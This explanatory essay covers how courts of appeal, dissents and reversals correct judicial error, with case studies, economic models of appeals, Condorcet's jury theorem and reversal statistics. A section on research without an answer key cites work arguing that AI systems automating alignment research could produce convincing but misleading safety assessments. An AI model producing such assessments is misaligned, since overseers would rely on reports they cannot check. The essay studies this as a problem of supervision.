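# How appeals, dissents and reversals correct judicial error, and whether philosophical work by AI could be reviewed the same way

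## Courts of appeal, dissents and the meaning of judicial error

In an appeal, the party that lost a case asks a higher court to review the decision. Most legal systems allow at least one appeal, and the usual explanation is that trial judges make mistakes that somebody has to catch. When the judges of the higher court disagree, the majority decides. In many countries the outvoted judges may also publish their reasons, in an opinion called a dissent.

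Lawyers describe this process as the correction of error, which implies that there was a right answer the lower court missed. There is no independent list of right answers to check a ruling against, and judges disagree about how to find them. Some hold that the right reading of a statute is the meaning its words had when it became law, while others give more weight to its purpose, to earlier decisions or to moral principle. Philosophers of law also disagree about whether hard cases have right answers at all. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules have a settled core and an uncertain edge, where judges have to make a choice the law does not dictate. On his view, a judge at the edge can choose unwisely but cannot get the law wrong. Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the body of past legal decisions.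 That would mean a judge can get a hard case wrong, though nobody can look up whether she did. Courts have gone on reversing one another without settling whether such cases have right answers, so it is unclear what exactly they are correcting.

### One case through three courts

Lawyers still cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985) when they argue about how far an appeal should go. The case began in 1975, when Bessemer City, North Carolina, was hiring a recreation director. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher with degrees in social studies and education, was the only woman among the eight applicants. The four men on the hiring committee voted for a 24-year-old man with a recent degree in physical education, and the committee's one woman voted for Anderson. Anderson complained to the federal agency that handles job discrimination, which found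 reasonable cause to believe her. When talks with the city failed, she sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against job discrimination.

The federal courts of the United States have three levels, and many countries have a similar system. The lowest, the district court, holds the trial, where a single judge hears the witnesses and, if there is no jury, decides what happened. Anderson's trial took two days, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Anderson*, and the judge heard from Anderson, from the man who got the job and from all five members of the committee. He found that Anderson was the best-qualified candidate, that the committee had asked only her how her spouse felt about her application, and that the men on the committee were biased against hiring a woman, and he ruled in her favor.

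The next level is the court of appeals, where panels of three judges normally decide by majority. They hear no witnesses. They read the trial record and the lawyers' written arguments, and they may question the lawyers in a short hearing. The judges who took Anderson's case went through the evidence, concluded that the trial judge's findings were wrong and reversed his decision, so Anderson lost. She then asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling. Its nine justices sit together and choose nearly all of their own cases. In March 1985 they reversed the court of appeals without dissent, holding that it should have left the trial judge's findings alone. Most cases never reach the Supreme Court, and if this one had not, the trial judge would have been regarded as the one who erred.

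Often a higher court remands a case, which means that it sends the case back for the lower court to decide again. Marlean Ames had worked for Ohio's youth services department since 2004. In 2019 she applied unsuccessfully for a new position there, and the department then moved her back to an earlier job at little more than half her hourly pay. She sued, claiming that the department had discriminated against her for being straight. As the law firm Proskauer's *Ames v. Ohio Dep’t of Youth Servs* recounts, she lost in the district court without a trial and lost again on appeal. Both courts required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority, and she had shown none. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement and, as Amy Howe (2025) reported in *Supreme Court rules for straight woman*,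 returned the case to the lower courts to reconsider under the proper standard. In March 2026, according to Law360's *Ames v. State of Ohio Department of Youth Services*, a federal judge in Ohio refused her $466,000 in legal fees because she had won her appeal but not yet her case.

Overruling differs from reversal. A court overrules when it rejects a rule from an earlier case in a later one, and the parties to the earlier case normally keep their result. In *Ames*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to criticise the whole three-step test that courts use for discrimination claims. He thought it had no basis in the statute and was willing to consider overruling it if the parties in a future case asked, but the test remains in force for now.

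### What a reviewing court may look at

How much of a decision an appeal checks depends on the standard of review, the rule that sets how much the higher court defers to the lower court.

On a pure question of law, the reviewing judges read the statute and the precedents afresh, without deferring to the lower court. In *Ames*, the justices considered whether Title VII allows courts to set a higher bar for members of a majority group. They relied on the text, which protects every "individual", and on their own earlier cases. They rejected the higher bar even though five regional courts of appeals had used it.

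Findings of fact are treated very differently. Under the federal rules, an appeals court may set aside a trial judge's finding only if it is "clearly erroneous". The justices explained in *Anderson* that this requires the reviewing judges to have a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. If the trial judge's account of the evidence is plausible on the whole record, they must let it stand, even when they are convinced that they would have weighed the evidence differently. The same standard applies whether a finding is based on documents or witnesses, though findings about which witness to believe get even more deference. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *United States v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1949) that a choice between two permissible views of the evidence is not clear error.

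When an appeal court reviews findings of fact only for clear error, two courts can make opposite findings about the same events and both findings can survive appeal, though at most one can be true. This issue arose in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cooper v. Harris* (2017), a dispute over race and electoral districts in North Carolina, after a state court and a federal court had reached different findings on the same matter. The justices said that review for clear error presupposes that there are often two plausible views of the evidence. Even if the state court had one of them, the federal court might have the other, and the justices had to decide only whether the federal court's view was permissible.

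Appeals courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. The opinion in *Anderson* also argues that repeating the trial judge's work "would very likely contribute only negligibly to the accuracy of fact determination" and would use up a great deal of judges' time. That is an empirical claim about the value of a second review, and it could be false.

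Another filter is the doctrine of harmless error, which lets a court agree that the judge below erred but uphold the result because the error made no difference. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953), four Black prisoners whom North Carolina had sentenced to death had asked a federal judge for habeas corpus, an order to release someone whom the state holds unlawfully. They said that the state had used coerced confessions and had kept Black people off the juries. The Supreme Court had earlier declined to hear their cases, and the federal judge counted this against them. The justices agreed that he should not have, but the majority called the error harmless because he had also tried to work through the constitutional questions as if the refusals had never happened. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, did not believe that the judge had managed to put the refusals out of his mind,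 and would have sent all the cases back. Neither Black nor the majority could know, because calling an error harmless means guessing what the same judge would have decided without it.

Appeals also mostly stay within the record, so an appeals court usually can't consider a point that no lawyer raised at trial. "Affirmed" can therefore mean different things. On a question of law, it means the judges think the lower court was right, but on a question of fact, it means they think a sensible judge could have found what this one did. When the Supreme Court declines to take a case, its refusal may mean even less. The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen* notes in its background to the case that the justices might turn down an appeal for lack of a major constitutional issue even if most of them thought the state courts had decided it wrongly.

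### Three things that lawyers call error

It helps to separate three complaints that a reviewing court can have, since all of them go by the name of error.

The plainest kind of judicial error is a lower court's breach of a settled rule. The rule in Anderson's case required the appeals judges to leave plausible findings alone, but they reweighed the evidence. A reader can see this error from the text of the rule and an account of what the judges did, without having a view about whether judges should follow original meaning or moral principle. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse, though they disagreed about much else.

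Another complaint is that a decision contradicts itself or fails to address evidence in the record. Justice Robert Jackson accused his colleagues in *Brown v. Allen* of contradicting themselves. They held that a state prisoner must ask the Supreme Court for review before he turns to a lower federal court, and some of them also held that the Supreme Court's refusal means nothing. Jackson thought that they could take either position "but not, rationally, both". One could reply that the requirement gives the justices a chance to intervene, even if their refusal means nothing. A reader can weigh Jackson's charge against that reply, and judge whether the two positions are consistent, without deciding what the law of habeas corpus ought to be.

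The remaining complaint is that the court reached the less defensible answer in a hard case. *Brown* drew this complaint too. Black people made up about a third of the population of Forsyth County, where Brown's grand jury sat, but only 16 percent of the taxpayers on the list from which the county had drawn its jurors since 1949. Each pool of 44 to 60 jurors now included four to seven Black people, who had been systematically excluded from earlier juries. The majority concluded that the county had given up its discriminatory practice. Justice Black answered that less discrimination than before was not the impartial selection that the Constitution requires, and that the state had not explained the remaining gap. Both sides had the same figures and cited the same Constitution, and neither had misquoted a rule or lost a document. To decide which side erred, one has to decide what the Constitution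 demands of a jury list. The answer depends on a theory of how to read constitutions, and lawyers disagree about which theory is right.

A supreme court regularly turns contested questions into settled ones, which makes lower-court errors on those questions easy to detect. Before the Supreme Court rejected the "background circumstances" rule in June 2025, a panel in one of the five circuits that used it could believe it was following precedent. A panel that applied the rule today would be making an error that a law student could spot. But such errors are measured against the supreme court's answer, so detecting them doesn't show whether that answer was good.

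### "Infallible only because we are final"

Jackson's separate opinion in *Brown v. Allen* contains the best-known remark on this difficulty. He wrote that whenever one court reviews another, it will reverse some percentage of the decisions, because people on different courts normally differ in outlook. So "reversal by a higher court is not proof that justice is thereby better done". He had no doubt that a super-Supreme Court, if there were one, would reverse a substantial proportion of the Supreme Court's reversals of state courts. He concluded that the justices are "infallible only because we are final".

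If higher courts reversed only when the court below was wrong, and were good at telling when it was, a further court above them would have little to correct. Jackson expected that a court above the Supreme Court would overturn a "substantial proportion" of its reversals. No such court exists to test this, but the Anderson litigation looks like a small example one level down, where a reversal that seemed to correct an error was found on review to be mistaken. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and Jackson had no figures either. He made the point in arguing that federal judges should reopen state convictions much less often. He complained that the prisoners' petitions almost always asked for a new opinion on facts, such as whether a confession was voluntary, that a jury and several judges had already considered. Black, who had the same petitions in front of him, thought the claims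 had too much support in the record to turn away.

Jackson did not say so, but his scepticism seems to apply to some reversals more than others. A super-Supreme Court would presumably uphold most reversals that rest on a broken rule or an overlooked document. It would disagree with the justices over jury lists and close calls on the evidence, where a judge's outlook has the most influence. If that is right, the reversal rate includes both real corrections and differences of opinion, so the rate alone does not show how many reversals are corrections.

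Correcting errors is not the main purpose of the highest court either, at least in the United States. William Howard Taft, the former president who became Chief Justice in 1921, persuaded Congress to give the Court control over its docket. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's lecture *William Howard Taft and the Importance of Unanimity* (2002) describes his reasoning. Taft thought that the trial courts and courts of appeals gave individual litigants all the justice they required, and that the Supreme Court was there to keep the law uniform and decide important questions.

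### What a dissent is for

If finality settles a case without showing that the answer was right, there is some reason to keep the losing argument where people can find it. The early Supreme Court did this by default, because each justice gave his own opinion in turn, as British judges did, and readers counted the opinions to learn who had won. John Marshall, who became Chief Justice in 1801, replaced this practice with a single opinion of the court. Thomas Jefferson complained that the new opinions were "delivered as if unanimous" when they might have the support of a bare majority and the silence of "lazy or timid associates". Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* of Melvin Urofsky's *Dissent and the Supreme Court* recounts this history and quotes the classic defence of dissent. Charles Evans Hughes, a former justice who would soon return to the Court as its chief, wrote in 1928 that a dissent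 is an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day". Later majorities have adopted the views of some dissents.

Most effects of dissents are less dramatic. American appellate judges circulate drafts before they publish, so the judge writing for the majority sees the objections in advance and has to answer them or change the text. O'Connor called this "riding herd on the majority", a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. A dissenter can also limit the damage by spelling out how little the majority has decided, which gives lawyers in later cases grounds for reading the decision narrowly. O'Connor also thought that a dissent shows the losing side that someone on the court understood their view and took it seriously.

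Dissents also matter to other courts. When one judge on a panel of three writes that the other two are wrong, the losing party can show the opinion to the court above as evidence that the question is open. Lower courts pay attention to dissents too. By the time of *Brown v. Allen*, some justices were noting their dissent when the Court refused to hear a case, as two of them did when Brown first asked for review. Jackson observed that every lower court attached importance to the presence or absence of such notes, whatever the official doctrine was. Occasionally a dissent matters to the legislature. Adam Feldman records in *Empirical SCOTUS* (2019) that after the Court ruled 5–4 that Lilly Ledbetter had sued too late over unequal pay, several members of Congress quoted or invoked Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in the debate on a bill to undo the ruling.

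### The case for silence

Taft wrote that most dissents "are a form of egotism" and only weaken the prestige of the Court. He also argued that people plan their lives and business around the law, so on many questions it matters more that the law is certain than which way it goes. A committee he chaired had drafted the code of judicial ethics of his day, which discouraged dissent in courts of last resort except over conscientious differences on fundamental principle. Chief Justice John Roberts made a similar argument in 2006, saying that unanimous decisions are harder to overturn and that 5–4 decisions make it harder for the public to see the Court as impartial. The law professor Suzanna Sherry has gone further and proposed abolishing dissents, separate opinions and signatures to make justices less like celebrities.

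Cass Sunstein's *Unanimity and Disagreement on the Supreme Court* (2014) found the empirical basis of the arguments for unanimity fragile. From 1801 to 1940, at least one justice dissented in only 8.4 percent of cases. Dissent became routine in 1941 and has remained so. Sunstein doubts that the justices suddenly began to disagree more. He distinguishes actual consensus from a norm of consensus, under which judges keep their disagreements to themselves. He thinks the change in 1941 was largely a collapse of that norm, helped by a new Chief Justice, Harlan Fiske Stone, who did not mind dissents and wrote many.

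The private records of Taft's Court support him. According to O'Connor, the historian Robert Post found in them that for 30 percent of the Court's unanimous opinions, at least one justice had changed the vote he cast in conference. For a further 12 percent, at least one justice who had passed or voted tentatively had joined the others. Some of these justices had changed their minds or won changes to the draft, but others joined opinions they still disagreed with. Louis Brandeis joined one with the note "I think this is woefully wrong, but do not expect to dissent." Where a norm discourages dissent, agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence that they are right, because a unanimous decision may conceal doubts that a later reader would want to know about. Hughes welcomed unanimity when no justice had to give up a conviction, but thought merely formal unanimity undesirable in a court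 of last resort.

Some courts do not let judges publish dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the final authority on EU law, deliberates in secret and issues a single judgment with no vote count. Many courts in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe have worked the same way, although Germany's constitutional court has allowed published dissents since the early 1970s. Sunstein quotes Ginsburg's explanation that a nameless judgment with no dissent is supposed to make the public see the law as "dependably stable and secure". National governments nominate the Court of Justice's judges for renewable six-year terms, so secrecy also keeps governments from punishing judges for their votes.

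Without published dissents or vote counts, an outsider cannot tell a judgment that passed by one vote from one that nobody opposed. The court's advocates general are a partial substitute. In many cases, they publish a reasoned opinion on the right outcome before the judges decide. When the judges disagree with that opinion, readers can compare the judgment with a worked-out alternative. But an advocate general writes before the judgment, and so cannot do a dissenter's main job, which is to answer the reasoning that prevailed.

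### Research without an answer key

The same puzzle arises in some research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith defines conceptual research as work that people must evaluate by thinking and arguing about it, because they cannot rely on experiments or formal proof and do not find out later whether they were right. Einstein's work on relativity does not count, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Philosophy does count, and so does conceptual alignment research, which includes criticism of safety proposals that nobody can test yet, attempts to say what an agent is, accounts of how an AI system might come to do harm, and overall arguments that a system is safe. Many researchers hope to hand alignment research over to AI systems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues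 argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no system is trying to deceive anyone, because so much of the work consists of "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise. A reviewer can catch a misreported source or a conclusion that contradicts its own premises. But if she rejects an argument because it takes the less defensible side of a hard question, she is in the same position as Jackson's justices, and her rejection may reflect only a difference in outlook.

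## Formal models of why a second hearing reduces error

Economists who model appeals usually assume that every case, even a hard one, has a correct outcome, that courts sometimes miss it, and that a second hearing costs money. They then ask when a second hearing is worth having. It isn't obvious that it ever is, because the second court also makes mistakes and the money could have gone into better trials.

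### Letting the losing side choose

The standard model comes from *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell argued that appeals make use of what losing parties know about whether the decision was wrong. A loser who saw the judge misread a contract has good reason to think it was, while a loser who broke the contract usually knows that too. The state can't tell the two apart, but it can make appeals expensive enough that mostly the first kind of loser appeals.

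Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process"* (1996) gives, in a footnote, the condition under which an appeal is worth its cost only to people whom the trial court wronged. The condition is R<sub>e</sub> > c > R<sub>n</sub>, where c is the cost of appealing, R<sub>e</sub> is the expected gain from an appeal if the trial court erred, and R<sub>n</sub> is the expected gain if it did not. R<sub>e</sub> is larger than R<sub>n</sub> because the reviewing court is more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one.

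Suppose $100,000 is at stake and the reviewing court gets 90 percent of cases right. A wronged loser can expect $90,000 from an appeal, and a loser who deserved to lose can expect $10,000. If an appeal costs between $10,000 and $90,000, only the wronged loser will appeal. If it cost only $4,000, both would appeal, but a court fee of $10,000 would raise the cost to $14,000 and deter the loser who deserved to lose. If it cost $120,000, neither would appeal, but a subsidy of $50,000 would lower the cost to $70,000 and lead the wronged loser to appeal.

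Real litigants don't sort themselves this neatly, because some misjudge their chances and some have more money or more at stake than others. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 trials end in the wrong decision, and that the losers appeal 80 percent of the wrong decisions and 10 percent of the right ones. That makes 160 justified appeals and 80 unjustified ones. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time corrects 144 of the 160 and wrongly reverses 8 of the 80. That leaves 64 errors: 16 that the reviewer missed, 40 that nobody appealed and 8 new ones.

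If the same reviewer instead hears 240 cases drawn at random, only about 48 of them will have been wrongly decided. The reviewer corrects 43 of those and wrongly changes 19 of the 192 correct decisions, so about 176 errors remain overall. The table also includes a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin.

| Reviewer | Errors left after 240 appeals | Errors left after 240 random reviews |
|---|---|---|
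| Right 90 percent of the time | 64 | 176 |
| Tosses a coin | 160 | 272 |

With these numbers, the coin-tosser who hears appeals leaves fewer errors than the careful reviewer who gets a random sample. Two thirds of the appealed decisions are wrong, so even random reversals correct more errors than they create. Much of the benefit of an appeal system therefore comes from who asks for review. More review isn't always better. If the careful reviewer decided all 1,000 cases again, 100 errors would remain, more than if the reviewer heard only the 240 appeals, because most of the extra decisions were already right and the reviewer would wrongly reverse some of them.

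But the coin-tosser's 160 could not last, because when a court tosses coins, a loser who was wronged and one who deserved to lose have the same chance of winning on appeal. R<sub>e</sub> then equals R<sub>n</sub>, and no fee can deter the second kind of loser without also deterring the first. If appeals were cheap, every loser would appeal, and 500 of the 1,000 decisions would end up wrong. The losers' choice of whether to appeal accounts for much of the reduction in error only as long as they believe that the reviewers look at the merits.

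The model also gives a reason to prefer appeals to better trials. To reduce errors to 64 without appeals, the trial courts would have to raise their accuracy from 80 to 93.6 percent and spend the extra money on all 1,000 cases, whereas an appeals court spends it on only 240. Whether appeals are cheaper in practice depends on what accuracy costs at each level, which the model does not specify.

The saving also depends on wronged people coming forward. If only 20 percent of them appealed and nothing else changed, 172 errors would remain. In *The Economics of Appeals*, Hylton and Kim (2026) model the litigant's decision whether to appeal and find that civil plaintiffs are reluctant to, while civil defendants and convicted criminals are inclined to. A wronged litigant who expects to lose again has as little reason to appeal as one who deserved to lose, and Hylton and Kim conclude that if the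 parties are pessimistic enough, appeals courts do little to correct errors or control judges.

### Should a court treat the appeal itself as evidence?

In *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995), Edward Schwartz objected that Shavell's sorting would break down if it worked perfectly. If only victims of error appealed, rational judges would realize this and reverse every appealed decision without reviewing it. Losers would then learn that an appeal always succeeds, and people who deserved to lose would appeal too. In the example with 1,000 cases, reversing all 240 appealed decisions would leave 120 errors, but once every loser appealed, reversing every decision would leave 800.

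The judges would then have to stop reversing automatically, which would discourage undeserving appeals and make automatic reversal attractive again. Schwartz doubted that the game had any stable solution. He didn't think costs could separate deserving from undeserving appellants instead, because the state cannot charge the undeserving more and a bad appeal probably costs about as much to prepare as a good one.

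Shavell anticipated this difficulty in the original article and proposed that the rules of procedure forbid judges to count the fact of an appeal in the appellant's favor. Schwartz replied that such a rule is not "subgame perfect", a term from game theory for a plan that nobody would want to abandon halfway through. Once an appeal has been brought, the judge can reach the right answer more often by using everything she knows, which the rule forbids. Shavell answered by pointing to how judges behave. The teachers of civil procedure he had asked agreed that a judge who cited the appeal as a reason for her ruling would seem to act improperly, and might even commit a reversible error.

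Shavell's position seems stronger in practice, partly because the sorting is imperfect and only two thirds of the appeals in the example are justified. Suppose the careful reviewer reads a file and concludes that the trial judge was right. Even given that the loser appealed, the chance that the decision was wrong is only 18 percent, so she should affirm. The fact of the appeal would change her vote only if her own reading were right less than two thirds of the time. Schwartz's objection therefore matters most where reviewers are often wrong. On questions of fact, American courts also lean the other way, because the clear-error rule favors the trial judge's finding.

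Schwartz also objected that Shavell's model lets people choose whether to appeal but not whether to sue. If trials became more accurate, some people with bad claims would not sue. A model that holds the flow of lawsuits fixed leaves out this effect and so understates the value of better trials. Shavell replied that trial judges would still make mistakes even if every plaintiff had a good claim, because they also have to set damages.

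### The threat of review

A count of corrected decisions leaves out any mistakes that the prospect of an appeal prevents. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) considers a judge who knows the right decision but would rather make a different one, perhaps because he has his own idea of what is proper or because someone has bribed or threatened him.

Suppose the correct award is $100,000, the judge wants to give the plaintiff $60,000, and an appeal costs each side $10,000. If he awards $60,000, the plaintiff will appeal, because she would net $90,000. She gains nothing by appealing an award of $90,000, so he awards that and nobody appeals. In general, the judge picks the decision he likes best among those within c of the correct one, where c is again the cost of an appeal. Making appeals cheaper narrows that range. Someone who looked only at the court records would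 find no appeals or reversals, and might conclude that the appeals court had no effect.

When there is a court between the trial judge and the top court, it also wants to avoid an appeal, so it stays close to what the top court would decide, and the trial judge stays close to what the middle court would decide. His decision can differ from the top court's preference by at most the sum of the costs of appeal at each level. With two levels above him and a cost of $10,000 at each, the difference can be at most $20,000.

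Shavell compares this with random monitoring, where an official checks a share of decisions and punishes the judges who got them wrong. If a judge values deciding his own way at 10 and being punished at −30, the official has to check more than a quarter of all decisions to deter him, and must pay for the checks even when every judge decides correctly. Losing parties watch their own cases anyway, which Shavell calls "monitoring from below by an informed party". Random monitoring also has an advantage, because a severe enough penalty can make the judge give the correct award, while the threat of appeal still lets him depart from it by up to $10,000. Shavell concludes that either method can be the better one. If only one side can appeal, as when someone contests a decision about Social Security benefits, mistakes in that side's favor are never reviewed.

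His cleaner results depend on how well the judge can predict appeals. When the judge can't tell whether a particular litigant will appeal, some appeals occur, at a cost to society. A harsher penalty for reversal then improves decisions, which it could not do when the judge avoided every appeal. The appeals process may still cost more than it is worth.

An unpredictable appeals court causes a worse problem, because the trial judge then aims at the average ruling he expects from it. Shavell gives an example in which the right decision is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the judge would choose 1 if there were no appeals. The prospect of appeal pushes him to 1.49. If errors do serious harm when the right decision is 1 and hardly any when it is 2, everyone would have been better off without appeals. Disagreement among appellate judges does less damage if their views are correct on average and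 no one can predict who will hear the case, because the trial judge then acts as though the appeals court were always right.

High courts that choose their own cases face a further trade-off. Shavell (2010) argues that an appeal with little chance of success isn't worth hearing, that a strong one deserves a full hearing as of right, and that a court should first screen those in between. Screening saves money on the cases that reach the court, but his 2006 article shows that it can also weaken the threat of reversal, since a judge who knows that the higher court will turn away small mistakes has less reason to avoid them.

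All of this assumes that appeals judges want the right outcome. Shavell admits that this is not strictly true, because they are people with preferences of their own. If they have the same preferences as the trial judge, he writes, "the appeals process is valueless". They would affirm the wrong decisions that those preferences led the trial judge to make.

### Judges who expect someone else to check

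The same prospect of review could also make a trial judge careless. In *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (2014), Chopard, Marion and Roussey suppose that a judge dislikes both letting a wrong verdict stand and being reversed by a higher court. An appeals court makes a wrong verdict less likely to stand, so the judge may take less care to avoid one, but it also exposes the judge to reversal.

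A judge might lose ten hours of sleep over a wrong verdict that stands and four over a reversal. Without appeals, he loses ten hours over each error. If an appeals court catches 90 percent of errors, he can expect to lose only 4.6 hours per error, so he has less reason to be careful. If he lost fifteen hours over a reversal, he could expect to lose 14.5 per error and would work harder than without appeals. In this model, appeals make a judge less careful if he cares more about justice than about his reputation, since he can trust the higher court to correct his errors. In the full model, criminals also respond to how accurate the courts are, which makes the overall effect harder to predict.

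Judges who care about justice may take less care when an appeals court can fix their mistakes. Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, remark that, taken at face value, this would be a reason to appoint judges who don't care about the result. They compare the judge to someone typing a lunch order on a phone with autocorrect, who may type less carefully because the phone fixes most mistakes. But the phone also changes words that were right. Appeals courts can likewise reverse correct decisions, which gives a judge who cares about justice a reason to take more care, because a careful trial can also help the appeals court avoid a wrongful reversal.

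In Feess and Sarel's model, whether appeals make trial judges work harder depends on how much a trial judge's work helps the appeals court. If a careful trial improves the appeals court's accuracy at least as much as the trial judge's own, every trial judge works harder when there are appeals. Otherwise, only those who worry enough about their reputation do. American appeals judges work from the trial record, so a sloppy trial can mislead them too. Many civil-law appeals courts reconsider the facts from the beginning, and Feess and Sarel expect trial judges there to be more tempted to leave the work to others. When they wrote the paper, they had designed a laboratory experiment to test the model but had not yet run it.

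Suppose this carelessness raised trial judges' errors from 200 to 300 in 1,000 cases, with the same appeal rates and careful reviewer as in the earlier example. After appeals, 91 errors would remain. That is more than the 64 that would remain if trial judges were careful, but far fewer than the 200 that careful judges would leave without appeals. Trial judges would have to get about 700 cases wrong before appeals did more harm than good. If reviewers instead checked 24 percent of cases at random, a rise from 200 errors to only 232 would cancel the benefit of review.

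The risk that review makes judges careless therefore seems a serious objection to random or poorly aimed review, and a weaker one to appeals brought by wronged parties. The models show that this can happen, but none measures how often. In a 2019 preprint, Hubert also finds that litigants' appeals sometimes lead trial judges to put in less effort. He adds that a hierarchy of courts can encourage errors even among judges who want the same outcomes.

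### Why appeals courts sit in panels

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is 90 percent accurate. Several ordinary judges can reach that accuracy by voting. The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematics behind this, his jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose each judge has the same chance p of being right, p is more than half, and the judges' mistakes are independent of one another. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

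If three judges are each right with probability p, the chance that at least two are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At 70 percent each, that chance is 78.4 percent, and the chance that a majority of five is right is 83.7 percent. Three judges who are each right 80 percent of the time, like the trial judges in the example, reach 89.6 percent, so the careful reviewer could be a panel of three of their colleagues. Putting three judges on each of 1,000 trials would take 3,000 sittings and leave 104 errors. Using one judge per trial and three for each of the 240 appeals would take only 1,720 sittings and leave about 65 errors.

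The theorem works in reverse when judges are more often wrong than right, so adding judges makes a panel less accurate. If each judge has a 40 percent chance of being right, a panel of three is right only 35.2 percent of the time, and a larger panel does worse.

Judges' independence matters as much as their accuracy. Judges read the same briefs and went to similar law schools, and sometimes two of them rely on the one who prepared the case. Suppose three judges are each right 70 percent of the time, whether they decide independently or adopt a shared judgment. If they share a judgment in 80 percent of cases, the majority is right 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent if they always decide independently. Adding more judges of the same sort would never raise the panel's accuracy above 76 percent. Statisticians call such shared mistakes correlated errors, and researchers have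 found them among AI models too.

Shared judgment also changes what a reader can learn from the vote. When three independent judges with 70 percent accuracy agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single judge. A published dissent therefore helps a reader decide how far to trust the result. If the judges share a judgment in 80 percent of cases, a unanimous panel is right only 72 percent of the time, so unanimity is hardly better evidence than a split. Unanimity is also weaker evidence when judges keep their objections to themselves, as some did on Taft's Court.

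A panel may also make the same mistakes as the trial judge. Suppose it would do so in half of the wrongly decided cases. The 240 appeals would then leave 136 errors instead of 64, even though the panel did as well as before in every other case. This is a milder version of Shavell's point about judges with the same preferences.

Designers of panels also have to decide what the judges vote on. *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities* (2002), by the law professor Saul Levmore, discusses appellate courts' practice of requiring a majority for the result but not for any one set of reasons. Suppose a buyer can win only by showing that there was a valid contract and that the seller broke it. If one judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract and the third only the breach, the buyer loses the vote on the result by two to one, although two of the three judges agree with her on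 each point.

If the buyer is right on both points, and each judge has a 70 percent chance of getting each point right, a panel that votes on the result finds for her 48.5 percent of the time. A panel that votes on each point separately finds for her 61.5 percent of the time. When she is wrong on both, voting on the result is slightly more accurate, at 97.7 percent against 95.3. Neither method is always better, but when judges give their reasons in separate opinions, a reader can at least see that the buyer lost even though there was no majority against her on either point.

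### Where the models need a right answer

Every figure so far, including Shavell's 200 wrong decisions and each judge's 70 percent, depends on there being a fact about which outcome is correct. That assumption seems fair when a decision breaks a settled rule or contradicts itself. But there may be no such fact in a close case about what a constitution requires.

Suppose that 80 of the 200 errors were broken rules or faulty reasoning, and the other 120 were answers to hard questions that the reviewers would find less defensible. Suppose too that losers appeal both kinds at the same rate. The careful reviewer reverses 152 decisions in all. About 58 of these reversals correct a plain mistake, and 8 spoil a decision that was right. In the remaining 86, the reviewers replace the trial judge's view of a hard question with their own. The reversal rate, at 63 percent of appeals, would be the same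 whether those 86 were improvements or not. (It is also well above what most real appeals courts record.)

Shavell's sorting still works for plain mistakes. A losing party can see that the judge overlooked a document, and so can the reviewers, so an appeal on that ground is more likely to succeed than one without it. On hard questions, losing parties decide whether to appeal based on how they expect the panel to think. A prisoner whose claim fits the judges' outlook will file, while another with an equally good claim that the judges dislike may not.

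Shavell notes that if the appeals court's aims differ from society's, the threat of review would lead trial judges to conform to the court's aims, whether or not the court was right. That still has some value because it keeps the law uniform, as Taft wanted. The models of effort also still apply, except that a judge who fears reversal on a hard question would put his extra effort into predicting how the panel will rule.

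Hard cases weaken Condorcet's theorem more than the other models. If Hart was right that judges at the uncertain edge of the law have to make a choice, there is no correct answer, so p, the probability that a judge is right, is undefined. A majority then shows only which view is more common on the bench. If Dworkin was right that hard cases have correct answers, p exists and the theorem holds. But nobody could check whether p was 70 percent, in which case a larger panel would reduce error, or 40 percent, in which case it would increase error.

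## Reversal rates and wrongful convictions

An economist can assume that 200 of 1,000 trials end in the wrong decision, but court records contain no such figure. They show only how many losing parties appealed and what the higher court did. Researchers therefore have to infer how often courts err from how often higher courts disagree with them, and this inference is usually weak. Better evidence exists in a few areas. DNA tests have proved that some convicted people were innocent, and when several judges draw cases from the same pool, the differences in how they decide give a minimum for how often they are wrong.

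### Official reversal rates

In the year to September 30, 2025, the regional federal courts of appeals decided about 21,700 appeals on the merits and reversed 7.9 percent of them, according to tables that U.S. Courts publishes. The reversal rate was 11.5 percent in civil cases between private parties and 7.5 percent in criminal cases.

Small choices about what to count change these figures. The official total includes appeals that the judges dismissed and more than 2,000 rulings on whether a prisoner could appeal at all. Counting only appeals in which the judges affirmed or reversed the decision raises the rate to 10.5 percent. Even that is a little low, because the tables count partly reversed decisions as affirmed.

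The criminal figure includes an unusual result from the court of appeals in Washington, D.C., which reversed in 153 of 176 criminal appeals, while the rate for the rest of the country was 5.4 percent. The likely cause is President Trump's January 2025 pardon of people convicted over the attack on the Capitol. When a defendant is pardoned during an appeal, the court can cancel the conviction without deciding whether the trial judge made a mistake. If that is what happened, more than a quarter of the year's criminal reversals did not correct an error.

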